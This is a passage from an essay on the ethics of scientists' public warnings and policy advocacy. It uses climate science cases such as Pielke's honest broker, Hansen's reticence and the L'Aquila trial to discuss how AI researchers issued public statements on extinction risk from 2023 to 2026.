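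Research sometimes turns one kind of dispute into the other. American Scientist gives the example of stem cells. Scientists had learned to reprogram ordinary cells, which might give researchers a source of stem cells that hardly anyone objects to and so end the dispute over taking them from embryos. Evidence that brought estimates of the danger from AI closer together could have a similar effect. Researchers who want the public to treat AI as a tornado therefore have a reason to produce such evidence as well as to campaign.

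### Stealth advocacy

Pielke adds a fifth category for scientists who misrepresent their role. In *Stealth Issue Advocacy* (2010), he applies the term to scientists who say they are concentrating on the science when their real aim is to advance a political agenda. To meet this definition, a scientist must be trying to advance a policy while presenting herself as a pure scientist or a science arbiter.

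Pielke thinks stealth advocacy is worse than open advocacy because it uses the authority of science to hide a political aim. When a scientist advocates openly, listeners know to ask what she wants and can look for an expert on the other side, but a stealth advocate's listeners don't know they need to. If they find out, they may start to treat all scientific advice as politics, including advice from scientists who were honest with them.

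One of the book's case studies is the intelligence before the invasion of Iraq. Lackey (2008), in *Scientists and Democracy*, notes that everyone wants intelligence assessments to be free of policy preferences, but complains that many scientists argue for their own preferences without hesitation. The comparison supports a rule against stealth advocacy, but not against advocacy in general. An analyst who skewed her estimate to bring about a war would have deceived the public, while one who gave an accurate estimate and then resigned to campaign against the war would not.

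A stealth advocate may sincerely believe that "the science shows that we must halt AI". If she accepts the linear model, she may think that the facts determine the policy, and then reporting the facts and urging the policy will feel to her like the same thing. But no science could show that we must halt AI without a judgement about what a halt is worth, and by leaving that judgement out she violates Weber's principle of value-freedom.

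### The charge against RealClimate

An early test of Pielke's scheme was a long argument with RealClimate, a blog that climate scientists started in December 2004. In their launch statement, they promised to keep to scientific topics and stay out of the political or economic issues that climate change raises. A few months later, one of them, Michael Mann, told the magazine Mother Jones that the blog was a resource for people looking for an honest broker.

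Pielke (2005) disagreed in *More on Real Climate as Honest Broker*. Mann's interview had appeared in a special issue that portrayed climate politics as a fight between environmentalists and sceptics. Pielke granted that Mann had mostly done a very nice job of sticking to the science, but said that doing so in this setting meant taking a side. He concluded that Mann was unavoidably either contributing to advocacy or being used for it.

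A prominent climate scientist had emailed Pielke to explain why such criticism annoyed his colleagues. They thought they could discuss ice cores without discussing policy, but an academic was telling them that they must be either ignorant of their own motives or hiding them. The scientist wrote that conversations with people who have already decided that you are "either a fool or a knave" don't generally go well. Pielke called this a fair response but maintained that scientists who enter a public debate can't hide behind the science.

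Schmidt, who had cofounded the blog, gave his own answer in *Pielke père et fils in Nature* (2006). He saw the scientists' role as providing context and correcting bad scientific arguments, and said the scientists had criticised people who exaggerated the threat as well as people who wished it away. RealClimate (2009) made a similar point, that anyone could criticise the columnist George Will's misuse of climate science without having looked at his policy proposals.

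Schmidt has the stronger argument. Pielke defines a stealth advocate as someone who seeks to advance a political agenda, and a scientist isn't doing that when other people use their accurate remarks for an agenda of their own. If that were enough to make someone an advocate, no scientist could say anything true about a divisive subject without becoming one. Pielke's 2010 example has the same weakness. Jane Lubchenco, who ran the American government's oceanic and atmospheric agency, had told reporters that its role was to inform people rather than to convince them. Pielke replied that she obviously did want to convince people. No doubt she did, but he doesn't identify any policy she was promoting, and wanting people to believe that the climate is changing isn't the same as promoting a policy.

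But the bloggers could not fully keep their promise. In the Mother Jones interview, Mann said that action on climate change was, in his personal opinion, advisable. Under Schmidt's 2006 post, a colleague who signed himself "stefan" told a reader that cutting emissions and adapting to warming were both essential to "any responsible climate policy". Both remarks were about policy, though neither man was hiding anything, so it would be unfair to call this stealth advocacy. RealClimate now describes its discussion, more accurately, as "mostly" scientific and has open threads on political implications and possible solutions.

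### Where does a warning fit?

A scientist who warns the public without recommending a policy has no obvious place in Pielke's scheme. Suppose a researcher announces, unprompted, that AI has a 10% chance of killing everybody. She isn't a pure scientist, because she has gone to the public, or a science arbiter, because no decision maker put a question to her. She also isn't an issue advocate, because she isn't narrowing the choice of policies, or an honest broker, because she isn't setting out the options. Yet Pielke says there are no further roles. He singles out people who call themselves "science communicators" and says that doing so without thinking about one's role is a good recipe for stealth advocacy.

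This gap is odd because Pielke's own thought experiment begins with a warning. The people in the auditorium have nothing to decide until someone exclaims that a tornado is coming. The simplest fix would be to let a science arbiter speak before anyone asks, since decision makers can't ask about a danger they haven't heard of. Pielke could still fairly ask whether the arbiter was using the warning to promote a particular response without saying so.

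### Who writes the list?

An honest broker has to decide which options to list, and can't do it neutrally. For AI, the options run from subsidies to speed up development, through voluntary testing and licences, to an international ban that countries would enforce by bombing data centres, as Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed. Someone who proposes a treaty with inspections looks moderate if the list includes bombing, but extreme if the most drastic option listed is a licence. Even travel websites such as Expedia, Pielke's favourite example of an honest broker, earn money from hotels and have to decide which ones to show first.

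Pielke could reply that an imperfect list of options is less partisan than a single recommendation. When a reader asked in 2005 whether his blog was an honest broker or an issue advocate, he said that it was clearly an advocate on several subjects, and that the roles differ more in degree than in kind. This is sensible, but it makes the honest broker less distinct from the issue advocate, since both can try to describe fairly the options they dislike.

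A wider choice is not always better, either. In 1984 a British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed allowing regulated experiments on human embryos for up to fourteen days. The committee narrowed the options, and the reviewer in American Scientist credits it with finding a boundary that people with conflicting values could accept. The reviewer would rather have experts act as honest brokers of *scientific* alternatives, who disclose how little they know and how uncertain they are. For AI researchers, this could mean setting out the competing estimates of the danger and the reasons for each, which is closer to their expertise than listing possible treaties.

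Pielke agrees with his critics that it is very hard for one person to be an honest broker. Nobody knows everything relevant to a policy, and everyone has biases, so he thinks committees do it best. In his review in Issues in Science and Technology, Bruce Smith calls the honest broker, a person with no agenda and no predisposing values, "a unicorn". Pielke's safeguard against stealth advocacy is a broadly based committee, but Smith points out that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, is one already. Pielke accuses the IPCC of stealth advocacy because he thinks its analysis contains assumptions that favour certain policies.

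If no suitable committee has invited an alarmed researcher to join, she can therefore only advocate or do nothing, unless Pielke's scheme makes room for warnings. If she joins one, she may also want to advocate in her own name, as Yoshua Bengio does while chairing an international report on AI. Pielke says nobody can play both roles at the same time, so she would need to make clear each time which one she was playing.

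The scheme is least helpful when time is short. If the town appoints a committee on the solvent and it takes two years to compare filters with wells, people go on drinking the water in the meantime, so the town has in effect chosen to wait. An honest broker can reduce this problem by including delay among the options and describing the harm it would do, as the chemist did for the mayor. But Pielke's test doesn't help her decide when to stop comparing options and tell the mayor to shut off the supply, because it depends on how far people agree and how uncertain they are, not on how long they have. When people disagree and have little time, advocacy may be the more responsible choice.

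Dotson (2022) worries in *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?* that honest brokering can look feckless while governments do nothing. He prefers an idea from the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who thought no expert has the time, the information or the value-free viewpoint to identify the correct policy. Lindblom wanted experts to be "thoughtful partisans", who admit which interests they serve and look for steps their opponents could accept. Dotson's example is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Substitutes had made a ban easier to accept, and Greenpeace hired engineers to develop a refrigerator that didn't need the chemicals.

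A researcher who wants to halt AI development but can't achieve that could similarly work on safety tests that companies would agree to run. Dotson admits his approach tends to produce small changes. That is a serious drawback for someone who expects a catastrophe within ten years and thinks small changes won't prevent it.

### Edwards and Schmidt

On 31 July 2013, the Guardian published an article by Tamsin Edwards, a climate scientist at the University of Bristol, headlined "Climate scientists must not advocate particular policies". According to Alvarez, in *What Role for Experts in the Climate Debate?*, Edwards argued that advocacy by climate scientists had damaged trust in the science and that they have a "moral obligation to strive for impartiality". She also warned that people routinely ignore scientists' caveats that they are only giving an opinion. Susan Solomon, who had co-chaired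 the IPCC's 2007 report, similarly declined to say what governments should do about its findings, because she thought that was a choice for society and that science was only one input to it.

Writing for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning organization, Goldman (2013) replied to Edwards the same day in *Scientists Have a Responsibility to Engage*, arguing that climate scientists have the same right as other citizens to express their views. Grist's *Conservative hostility to science predates climate science* objected that Edwards had given no evidence of damage to trust, and doubted that it mattered much whether climate scientists backed particular policies.

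*Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists than previously thought* (PsyPost, 2017) describes an experiment in which a fictional scientist made six kinds of advocacy statement on Facebook. Five of them did not harm his credibility or that of his colleagues. *Navigating the Credibility Risks of Environmental Scientists’ Activism* reports two later experiments, in which people thought a scientist who took part in conventional activism was slightly less competent and more hypocritical, but no less persuasive. Civil disobedience also reduced trust in the scientist's field. A climate scientist who calmly states a view on policy therefore seems to risk little, while one who breaks the law for it risks more, both for herself and for her colleagues.

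Schmidt gave his view that December in a lecture to the American Geophysical Union, as Lieberman (2013) reported in *Gavin Schmidt … Speaking up and Speaking Out*. He read out a list of statements, such as that global warming should be in the high school science curriculum, and for each one asked the audience to raise their hands if they thought a scientist should avoid saying it. Fewer and fewer hands went up. He then told them that every statement was normative, meaning a claim about what people ought to do. He concluded that scientists who communicate widely can't avoid advocacy, so they should say what they are advocating, because otherwise other people will decide for them what their values are.

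This sounds like a retreat from 2006, when Schmidt insisted that RealClimate's work was just "interacting in the public realm". Schmidt (2015), in *What should climate scientists advocate for?*, went further and argued that scientists' public statements on politicized subjects are inevitably advocacy for some position, view or outcome. But he used the word more broadly than Edwards. Someone who wants schools to teach the greenhouse effect has made a value judgement, but she hasn't told any government what to do about emissions. A scientist can still avoid advocacy in the narrower sense of urging a policy on the danger itself.

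Schmidt's rules for responsible advocacy are more useful than his definition of it. He says a scientist should state her values truthfully, explain how they lead to the policy she favours, and distinguish her own conclusions from the scientific consensus. She should also acknowledge that people with other values would choose differently, and watch for ways her values might affect her objectivity. An AI researcher who wants a halt could say that she puts the chance of extinction at 30%, that this is higher than most of her colleagues' estimates, and that she would accept slower medical progress to reduce the risk. She could add that someone who shared her estimate might reasonably reject that tradeoff.

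Edwards could reply that a newspaper would print the 30% and the call for a halt and leave out the rest. It might, but anyone who looked could still find the researcher's full account, and nobody could accuse her of stealth. Edwards's rule would prevent the misleading headline, but only by stopping her from saying openly what she wants.

Schmidt told the lecture audience that scientists have a right to advocate for anything they like, as long as they make clear that they speak for themselves, and also a right not to advocate at all. Michael Mann demanded more, writing in The New York Times in January 2014 that it would be "an abrogation of our responsibility to society" for scientists to stay quiet about such a grave threat. But he defended his colleague James Hansen, who had called publicly for a carbon tax, by writing only that there is "nothing inappropriate" about scientists drawing on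 their knowledge to speak out about what their research implies. In the passages that Alvarez quotes, Mann treats speaking about the danger as a duty, but calling for a particular tax only as something scientists may do.

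## 2007 to 2020: Whether scientists warn too little

James Hansen, the NASA climate scientist whom Mann defended, thought his colleagues said too little, while Edwards and many of Schneider's critics worried about scientists who say too much. Hansen believed many of his colleagues privately feared for the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica but would not say so in public. If he was right, the public was hearing a milder forecast than many experts believed.

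### "Name one!"

A lawyer for car makers who were suing California's air regulator questioned Hansen about his statement that the sea was likely to rise by more than a metre this century if greenhouse gas emissions kept growing. Hansen conceded that he was not a glaciologist, and the lawyer asked him to identify glaciologists who publicly agreed with him, demanding, "Name one!" Hansen couldn't think of any on the spot, though he had sensed deep concern in his conversations and emails with glaciologists.

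In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise*, Hansen (2007) attributed scientists' silence to reticence. He thought it came partly from the scientific method, which rewards caution, and partly from incentives. In 1978 the glaciologist John Mercer had warned that global warming could destroy the West Antarctic ice sheet. Hansen noticed that the scientists who called Mercer alarmist gained more authority than Mercer did, and believed they also got research funding more easily. After Hansen published a 1981 paper on the effects of fossil fuels, the US Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund his group.

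This evidence is mostly anecdotal, and Hansen admitted he couldn't see how to prove his case. His best example came from a conference in the late 1980s, soon after he told Congress that human activity was warming the planet. Participants told a reporter that most of them would say in a secret ballot that greenhouse warming was probably under way. They objected to Hansen because he had told Congress "things that we are reluctant to say ourselves".

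In 2007 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 cm this century. The range left out any rapid change in how fast the ice sheets flow into the ocean, because the IPCC thought it didn't know enough to estimate it. The IPCC said so in the report, but journalists told their readers that the forecast had gone down. Hansen calculated that if the ice sheets added 1 cm to sea level between 2005 and 2015, and the amount doubled every decade, they would have added about 5 metres by 2095. He said that he couldn't prove the doubling time, which largely determines the result. If the amount doubled every twenty years instead, the total would be about half a metre.

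Hansen thought reticence was fine for the IPCC, whose authority rests on wide agreement, and that individual scientists could choose to stay within their "comfort zone". But he saw a huge gap between what scientists understood and what the public knew, and he held scientists responsible "as a community" for closing it. He proposed that the National Academy of Sciences study the threat to the ice sheets, and he wanted scientists to explain it to the public in plain language. These were proposals for warning the public, but he moved on to advocacy when he added that the world must keep further warming below 1 °C.

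### Forecasts and outcomes

If scientists are reticent, their forecasts should turn out too mild more often than too alarming. *Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) gathered earlier comparisons of climate forecasts, mostly the IPCC's, with what happened.

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 1990 report: temperature and sea level | Both rose less than the report's central projections |
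| 2001 report: sea level to rise by less than 2 mm a year | It rose by 3.3 mm a year from 1993 to 2006 |
| 2001 report: temperature | It rose by 0.33 °C in 16 years, in the upper part of the projected range |
| 2007 report: models of Arctic summer sea ice | The ice shrank much faster than any of the models had simulated |
| 2007 report: intense hurricanes likely to increase | Ten experts with a wide range of views broadly agreed in 2010 |

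The IPCC's projections also left out greenhouse gases from thawing permafrost, although permafrost holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere. Brysse and colleagues concluded that climate scientists err "on the side of least drama". They suggested that scientists value restraint, and so demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for an undramatic one. A general fear of being wrong would not explain this tendency to understate, since it should produce errors in both directions.

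They also described what happens to scientists who raise a false alarm. In February 1992 NASA warned that a hole in the ozone layer might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected and no hole appeared. The Washington Times accused the agency of crying wolf, and a NASA spokesman said it would issue no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". Brysse and colleagues knew of no case in which environmentalists had attacked scientists for being too undramatic. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told them he thought the best guesses of the IPCC's scientists were often more dire than what they published. If he could show this, it would be a serious charge, because it would mean the scientists had broken Merton's norm of disinterestedness.

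The comparisons don't fully support the claim that scientists warn too little. There are few of them, and some use much the same data. Sixteen years is a short time to test a climate forecast, and the first IPCC report erred in the alarming direction. A forecast can also be too low without anyone having been timid. Several of the 2007 report's authors said that leaving out the faster ice flow was the best judgement they could make with the information they had. A low number alone doesn't show whether a forecaster was afraid of drama or had no working model of the ice.

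Later comparisons give the idea less support. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) tested 17 temperature projections from models published since 1970. Ten matched the observed warming, four were too warm and three were too cool. Some of the misses came from wrong assumptions about future emissions, which physicists can't be expected to predict. After correcting for those, the researchers found that 14 of the 17 matched. The temperature projections therefore showed no clear tendency to overestimate or underestimate warming.

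The record on sea level is mixed. In 1996 the IPCC projected a rise of almost 8 cm over the next thirty years, and the actual rise was 9 cm, according to Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*. But the IPCC had underestimated the contribution of the ice sheets by more than 2 cm, so it must have overestimated something else, and its total was close partly by luck. The ice sheet underestimate supports Hansen on the one subject he was writing about. *A comparison between regional sea level projections and observations* (2026) found that projections were too low in some regions and too high in others, and that they tended to overestimate the rise from added water, such as melted ice.

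Gavin Schmidt, who worked on the temperature study, had already called the evidence for least drama "weak tea". In *The best case for worst case scenarios*, Schmidt (2019) pointed out that plenty of scientists make dramatic predictions. Some had forecast the imminent loss of Arctic sea ice by extending a curve, and others had forecast imminent global cooling. Schmidt said he had criticised them because their claims had little physical basis, not because he disliked drama. He also considered whether scientists play down the worst cases to keep the public hopeful, the reverse of Schneider's double ethical bind, and found little evidence of that either.

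His colleague "stefan" was not fully convinced. He replied that people who have always lived in a stable world find it hard to believe in a very different one, that colleagues ridicule anyone who takes a risky position, and that a report that many authors must approve tends towards what they can all accept. Another commenter, Urs Neu, added that scientists say little about developments they can't simulate.

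Neu's point is probably the part of the case for reticence that holds up. It fits the sea-level record, in which forecasters did well on the parts they could calculate and badly on the ice sheets. When an author leaves a danger out of an estimate because she can't put a number on it, many readers will assume the number is zero, even if she adds a caveat. AI researchers can calculate hardly anything about the risk of extinction, so if they reported only what they could model, they would report almost nothing.

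### Who decides that the evidence is good enough?

Statisticians call seeing an effect that isn't there a type 1 error, and missing one that is there a type 2 error. Scientists by convention guard mainly against the first, so they often want 95% confidence before they claim to have found something. Brysse and colleagues thought this was fine when no policy depends on the result. But if a delay could lead to a city being flooded, missing the danger may be much worse than a false alarm.

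The philosopher Richard Rudner had made the general argument in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. She should want very strong evidence that a drug is free of a lethal dose of poison, but can accept weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner concluded that scientists make value judgements as part of doing science. Weber had asked scholars to keep their values apart from their findings, but if Rudner is right, accepting a finding involves a value judgement. Philosophers call the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a claim "inductive risk", a term that Henschen, in *How Strong Is the Argument From Inductive Risk*, traces to Carl Hempel.

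Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that it isn't the scientist's job to accept or reject hypotheses. She can report how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide what to do. Suppose a glaciologist gives a one-metre rise in sea level a 20% chance. Someone building a beach hut may ignore that, but someone choosing a site for a nuclear power station shouldn't. No single standard of proof would suit both, but if the glaciologist reports the probability, each can apply their own.

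But Heather Douglas, who argued that scientists have the same duty as anyone else not to be reckless, thinks scientists make value judgments before they have any probability to report. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, she argues against keeping values out even of the assessment of evidence. In her best-known example, pathologists in a dioxin study looked at slides of the same rats' livers and disagreed about which ones showed cancer. Counting the doubtful slides as cancer risks overstating the danger of dioxin, and not counting them risks understating it. Any probability that researchers calculate later will depend on that choice. An AI researcher faces a similar choice when she has to decide whether to record a system's false answer to its testers as deception or as a misunderstanding.

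Douglas argues that values may affect how much evidence a scientist asks for, but may not count as evidence themselves. Wanting to spare a company expense, for example, is no reason to think that its product is safe.

A scientist may also have no precise probability to report. Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, argues that advisers can't avoid value judgements when they put their results into a form policy makers can use. Suppose an official report allows the word "likely" only for chances above 66%, and a scientist thinks the chance of a flood is between 55% and 75%. Whether she writes "likely" will depend on whether she would rather risk overstating the chance or understating it.

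These replies add to Jeffrey's advice more than they refute it. A scientist should still give a probability where she can, but she should also report the doubtful slides and how she counted them. And she has to decide for herself whether a danger is probable enough to mention, because other people can't weigh a danger they have never heard of.

### A threshold for warning

A simple formula, meant only as an illustration, shows what that decision depends on. Let p be the probability that the danger is real and L the loss if nobody averts it. If the danger is real, a warning has a chance e of averting the loss. If it isn't, the warning is a false alarm that costs C. The expected loss from staying silent is pL, and the expected loss from warning is p(1 − e)L + (1 − p)C. Warning is therefore the better choice when

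> p > C / (C + eL)

Suppose a false alarm causes a loss of 1 unit and the disaster a loss of 100. If the warning has a one in ten chance of averting the disaster, the threshold is about 9%. If it has a one in a hundred chance, the threshold is 50%. So a researcher who puts the danger at 10% should speak in the first case and keep quiet in the second. Two scientists who agree completely about the ice can therefore disagree about whether to warn anyone, because only one expects governments to listen. De George held that an engineer had a duty to go public only if she had good reason to expect success. In the formula, a poor chance of success raises the threshold, but a large enough loss can lower it again.

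The chance e has to allow for warnings that backfire. If a warning about a weapon is as likely to start a race to build it as to prevent one, e is about zero and the warning isn't worth giving, however likely the catastrophe is. The cost C includes needless fear and lost trust in the next person who gives a warning, as well as the money people waste on precautions.

Human extinction would be far more than a hundred times worse than a false alarm. If it is a million times worse, and a warning has only a one in a thousand chance of averting it, the threshold for warning is a probability of about 0.1%. Some people treat extinction as an unlimited loss because it would destroy every future generation. The threshold then falls to zero, and any danger of extinction that a researcher can't completely rule out justifies an alarm, however implausible it is.

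The alarms can also contradict each other. One researcher says that AI may kill everyone, and another says that without AI we may fail to stop a plague that kills everyone. Neither probability is exactly zero, so if each warning has some chance of working, both researchers should sound the alarm under the formula, and the public gets no help in choosing between them. If a false alarm leads people to ignore a later warning that is true, its cost, C, also includes some chance of extinction, and comparing one unlimited loss with another gives no answer.

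A researcher therefore needs to meet some standard of evidence before she uses a calculation like this. Schmidt shows roughly what that standard could be when he separates possible worst cases from impossible ones. He rules out an imminent release of Arctic methane large enough to seriously affect the global climate, because the Arctic doesn't hold enough methane and has been warmer in the past without such a release. But he also recalls that nobody predicted the Antarctic ozone hole. Scientists knew of the chemistry in theory but hadn't thought it important enough to include.

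The ozone hole is a reason not to require a tested model or a precedent, since a new kind of danger will have neither. It seems reasonable to require instead that a scientist can describe how the disaster would happen in enough detail for her colleagues to check for mistakes, and that they have checked and could not rule it out. Hansen's fears for the ice sheets pass this test. The methane release fails it, as would a researcher with only a bad feeling about AI, though she might still tell her colleagues about it in case one of them can explain it.

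### L'Aquila

The formula compares a warning with silence, but people in authority often reassure the public instead, which can be worse than either. On 31 March 2009, after months of small earthquakes in the Italian city of L'Aquila, the government's advisory commission on major risks met there. Before the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of the civil protection agency, told a television reporter that scientists saw no danger because the tremors were releasing energy, and he agreed that people could relax with a glass of wine. Six days later an earthquake killed 309 people. Relatives said that some of the dead had stayed indoors that night because of the reassurance, when they would normally have gone outside after a tremor. In 2012 a judge convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. In 2014 an appeal court acquitted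 the scientists and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, and in 2015 Italy's highest court upheld both decisions. Nobody could have predicted the date of the earthquake, but saying that the tremors made one less likely was bad science. A scientist has a strong reason to correct an official who gives the public such unfounded reassurance in her name, even if she would never have volunteered a warning.

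### Sentinels and witnesses

In 2020 *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, published two essays which held that scientists have a positive duty to speak. One was *What Is the Social Responsibility of Climate Scientists?* by Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science and one of Brysse's co-authors. Oreskes (2020) says that scientists have to act as sentinels who alert society to threats that ordinary people have no other way of discovering, which she describes as, in effect, a duty to warn.

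Her main example is Sherwood Rowland, a chemist who predicted that industrial chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons could destroy the ozone layer. She imagines what would have happened if he and his colleagues had published this only in scientific journals. Fifty years later, doctors notice a steep rise in cataracts and skin cancer, and farmers are losing crops and livestock. A commission finds the old papers too late to repair the damage. The story makes a good case that somebody had to tell the public. It had to be the chemists because hardly anyone else would have understood their papers.

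Oreskes also argues that scientists owe taxpayers something in return for funding most basic research. This argument doesn't apply to an AI researcher paid by investors, but she has a more direct obligation if she helped build a dangerous system.

When Oreskes and her colleagues asked environmental scientists about speaking in public, many said they would lose credibility, by which they turned out to mean credibility with other scientists. They often mentioned Hansen as a cautionary tale. Oreskes replies that she knows of no evidence that the public thinks less of him, and that he has won many prizes. But prizes don't show what the public thinks, and Hansen's own paper contains a little evidence that his public credibility did suffer. A friend from his hometown had congratulated him on his testimony to Congress, but felt bad after reading that other scientists objected to it. Hansen took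 this to mean that the friend thought Hansen had been proved wrong. If colleagues disapprove and a reporter writes about it, a scientist can lose credibility with the public too.

Oreskes asks for much more restraint about remedies. She thinks scientists should keep to their "proximate expertise", meaning the questions that their training equips them to answer, and an expert on a danger is usually not an expert on the solution. Oreskes trained as a geologist, so she will discuss storing carbon dioxide underground, but when reporters ask about carbon prices, she refers them to someone who studies them. Reporters don't always want the referral. One told her that his editor wouldn't mind if he quoted someone from Harvard who turned out to be wrong, but that he would get into trouble for quoting a mistake by someone from the University of Oklahoma.

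Rowland himself was less restrained. He insisted on controls on chlorofluorocarbons, and some colleagues thought this should exclude him from official assessments of ozone science. But he had a good claim to expertise on part of the remedy. He knew from the chemistry that the ozone layer would be safer if people stopped releasing these chemicals, though he couldn't work out from it what redesigning the world's refrigerators would cost.

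The other essay, *The Professional Ethics of Witnessing Professionals* (Thompson, 2020), was by Dennis Thompson, a political philosopher who founded Harvard's centre for ethics. He argues that professionals have an obligation to bear witness to existential threats, which is stronger than any obligation they have as citizens. He bases it on their expert knowledge, their influence and the privileges society gives them. The more knowledge and influence a person has, the stronger her obligation, and it is stronger still if political and business leaders are ignoring the threat. Professionals also have patients, students and clients to look after, so the obligation doesn't extend to every social problem.

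Thompson lists four ways to bear witness, in order of increasing activism:

1. reporting what the science has found;
2. warning of dire consequences if nobody acts;
3. criticising the people and companies that stand in the way;
4. lobbying for particular policies.

He calls all four "advocacy" and says professionals should do all of them. Here the word is used more narrowly, for only the fourth and perhaps some of the third. His reasons support the first two much better than the fourth, because they rest largely on expert knowledge, and Thompson concedes that whatever consensus experts have breaks down when the discussion turns to policy. He seems to recognize this, since he calls Oreskes's sentinel one of the most appropriate roles for a witness and treats it as stopping short of lobbying.

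Thompson uses Hansen to illustrate both the ideal and one of its risks. He praises Hansen's testimony to Congress, but writes that when Hansen later promoted nuclear power as an alternative to fossil fuels, he "appeared to be going beyond his own area of expertise". This mild criticism is perhaps a little unfair. Hansen had no special knowledge of nuclear power's costs or waste disposal, but he knew better than most people how quickly the world needed to stop burning coal, which is part of the case for nuclear power. Thompson himself says professionals may speak outside their field if they make their qualifications clear, and he doesn't say whether Hansen did.

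Thompson sets a looser standard of honesty than Schneider did. He thinks everything a witness says must be true, but she needn't tell the whole truth as she would in a scholarly paper. She may stress the dangers more than the uncertainties, as long as she doesn't omit facts that bear on how strong her claims are. Those facts include most of what a listener needs to know about her doubts, so his standard is closer to Schneider's than it first appears.

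### Each scientist or the profession?

Hansen put the onus on scientists as a community, but left open what any particular glaciologist had to do. Thompson suggests a division of labour. Scientists who are comfortable in public can work with their "more cloistered colleagues", who help them get the message right and then speak up if journalists distort it. A shy specialist may do more good by checking a colleague's article than by giving a bad interview. A profession could also leave most of the talking to people with secure jobs. Brysse and colleagues raise the possibility that women suffer more than men for seeming emotional about a danger, though they leave it as a question for further research. If that is so, a fair division of labour would take it into account.

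Dividing the work can also go badly wrong, as it did when the lawyer questioned Hansen. The glaciologists who shared his fears had in effect left the public part to him, so he looked like a crank. They could have prevented this without becoming campaigners. If one had signed a short statement saying that a rise of more than a metre was likely, Hansen could have named a glaciologist who agreed with him. So even if the profession shares the duty to warn, each member who believes in the danger has a part of it that takes little time and that she can't hand over. She should be willing to say what she thinks when asked and to let people quote her, though this may take some courage. She also shouldn't think less of a colleague's science because he spoke first.

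Scientists can't leave all the warning to an official panel either. The IPCC requires its authors to agree, which makes its reports authoritative but also tends to remove the more alarming possibilities. Brysse and colleagues suspect that the tendency towards least drama is stronger in such groups than in scientists who work alone. A panel could reduce the problem by printing each member's estimate instead of one range that they can all accept. Otherwise, some scientists need to publish their own estimates alongside the panel's and say clearly how they differ.

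If a profession has made no arrangement, the duty to warn falls on whoever is best placed to do it, which for Thompson depends on knowledge and influence. These don't always go together. Television weather forecasters reach huge audiences, but a 2016 survey found that less than half of those in the US believed that human activity was the main cause of recent climate change. A forecaster who doesn't believe in a danger can't honestly warn anyone about it. But Thompson also counts what professionals should know, so a forecaster's influence gives her a duty to study the evidence. If it persuades her, she will have few excuses for keeping it from her viewers.

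## 2023 to 2026: AI researchers' public statements and expert reports

By signing statements together, alarmed AI researchers have mostly avoided the trouble Hansen had naming a colleague who agreed with him. Four of these statements drew wide attention between March 2023 and July 2026. The fears behind them are similar, but the requests range from almost nothing to a worldwide ban.

| Statement | What the signatories assert | What they ask for |
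|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | AI companies are racing to build systems that nobody can understand or reliably control | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | AI carries a risk of human extinction | That the world treat reducing this risk as a priority, like pandemics and nuclear war |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | AI that far outperforms humans could cost people their jobs, their freedom or their lives | A ban on developing it until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it |
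| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | AI companies may be close to automating AI research, with effects that are hard to predict | US support for an international effort to build the tools for controlling the pace |

### Four statements

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about dangers from new technology, published the pause letter in the month that OpenAI released GPT-4. Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk signed it. The letter combines a warning with advocacy. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, suggest reading it as an attempt to use a checkpoint, meaning a moment when people can still decide not to build something dangerous. A specific demand suits that aim, because anyone can see whether the companies comply. But it also reduces the number of signatures, because someone who shared the fear but thought that a six-month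 pause would achieve nothing, or that Chinese companies would carry on, couldn't honestly sign.

Geoffrey Hinton was among those who didn't sign. He still worked at Google and thought a pause was unrealistic. He announced his departure at the start of May. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, recalls that Hinton cited his age but also warned that the technology was increasingly dangerous. Swoboda and colleagues say he left mainly so that he could criticise Google freely. Newspapers reported this at the time, but Hinton corrected them, saying he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google, which he thought had acted responsibly.

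By his own account, Hinton left Google to remove a conflict of interest, not to accuse the company of wrongdoing. People who hear a warning from a Google employee have to wonder what he is leaving out. Hinton was 75 and already famous, so he could resign more easily than most researchers to remove that doubt. His example doesn't show that a younger researcher who depends on her salary must resign before speaking publicly.

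At the end of May he signed the extinction statement, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The main clause of its single 22-word sentence is "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that organised it, said that experts found it hard to voice such concerns, and that a short statement would make this easier and show how many shared them. The statement is almost purely a warning. By Gavin Schmidt's reasoning, "should" makes it a value judgement, but it doesn't favour any policy over another, so a minister who wanted to fund safety research could have signed it alongside one who wanted to close the data centres.

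The sentence had to leave out a lot to get so much agreement. It gives no probability, date or remedy, so someone who puts the risk at 1% can sign it alongside someone who puts it at 50%. The head of a company could also sign it without changing anything at work.

The superintelligence statement, also from the Future of Life Institute, is plainly advocacy. Hinton and Bengio both signed it. In two and a half years, Hinton had moved from warning without proposing a remedy to backing a drastic one. Other signatories included Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's strategist, and Prince Harry. Bertrand Russell had sought a similar political balance among signatories in 1955.

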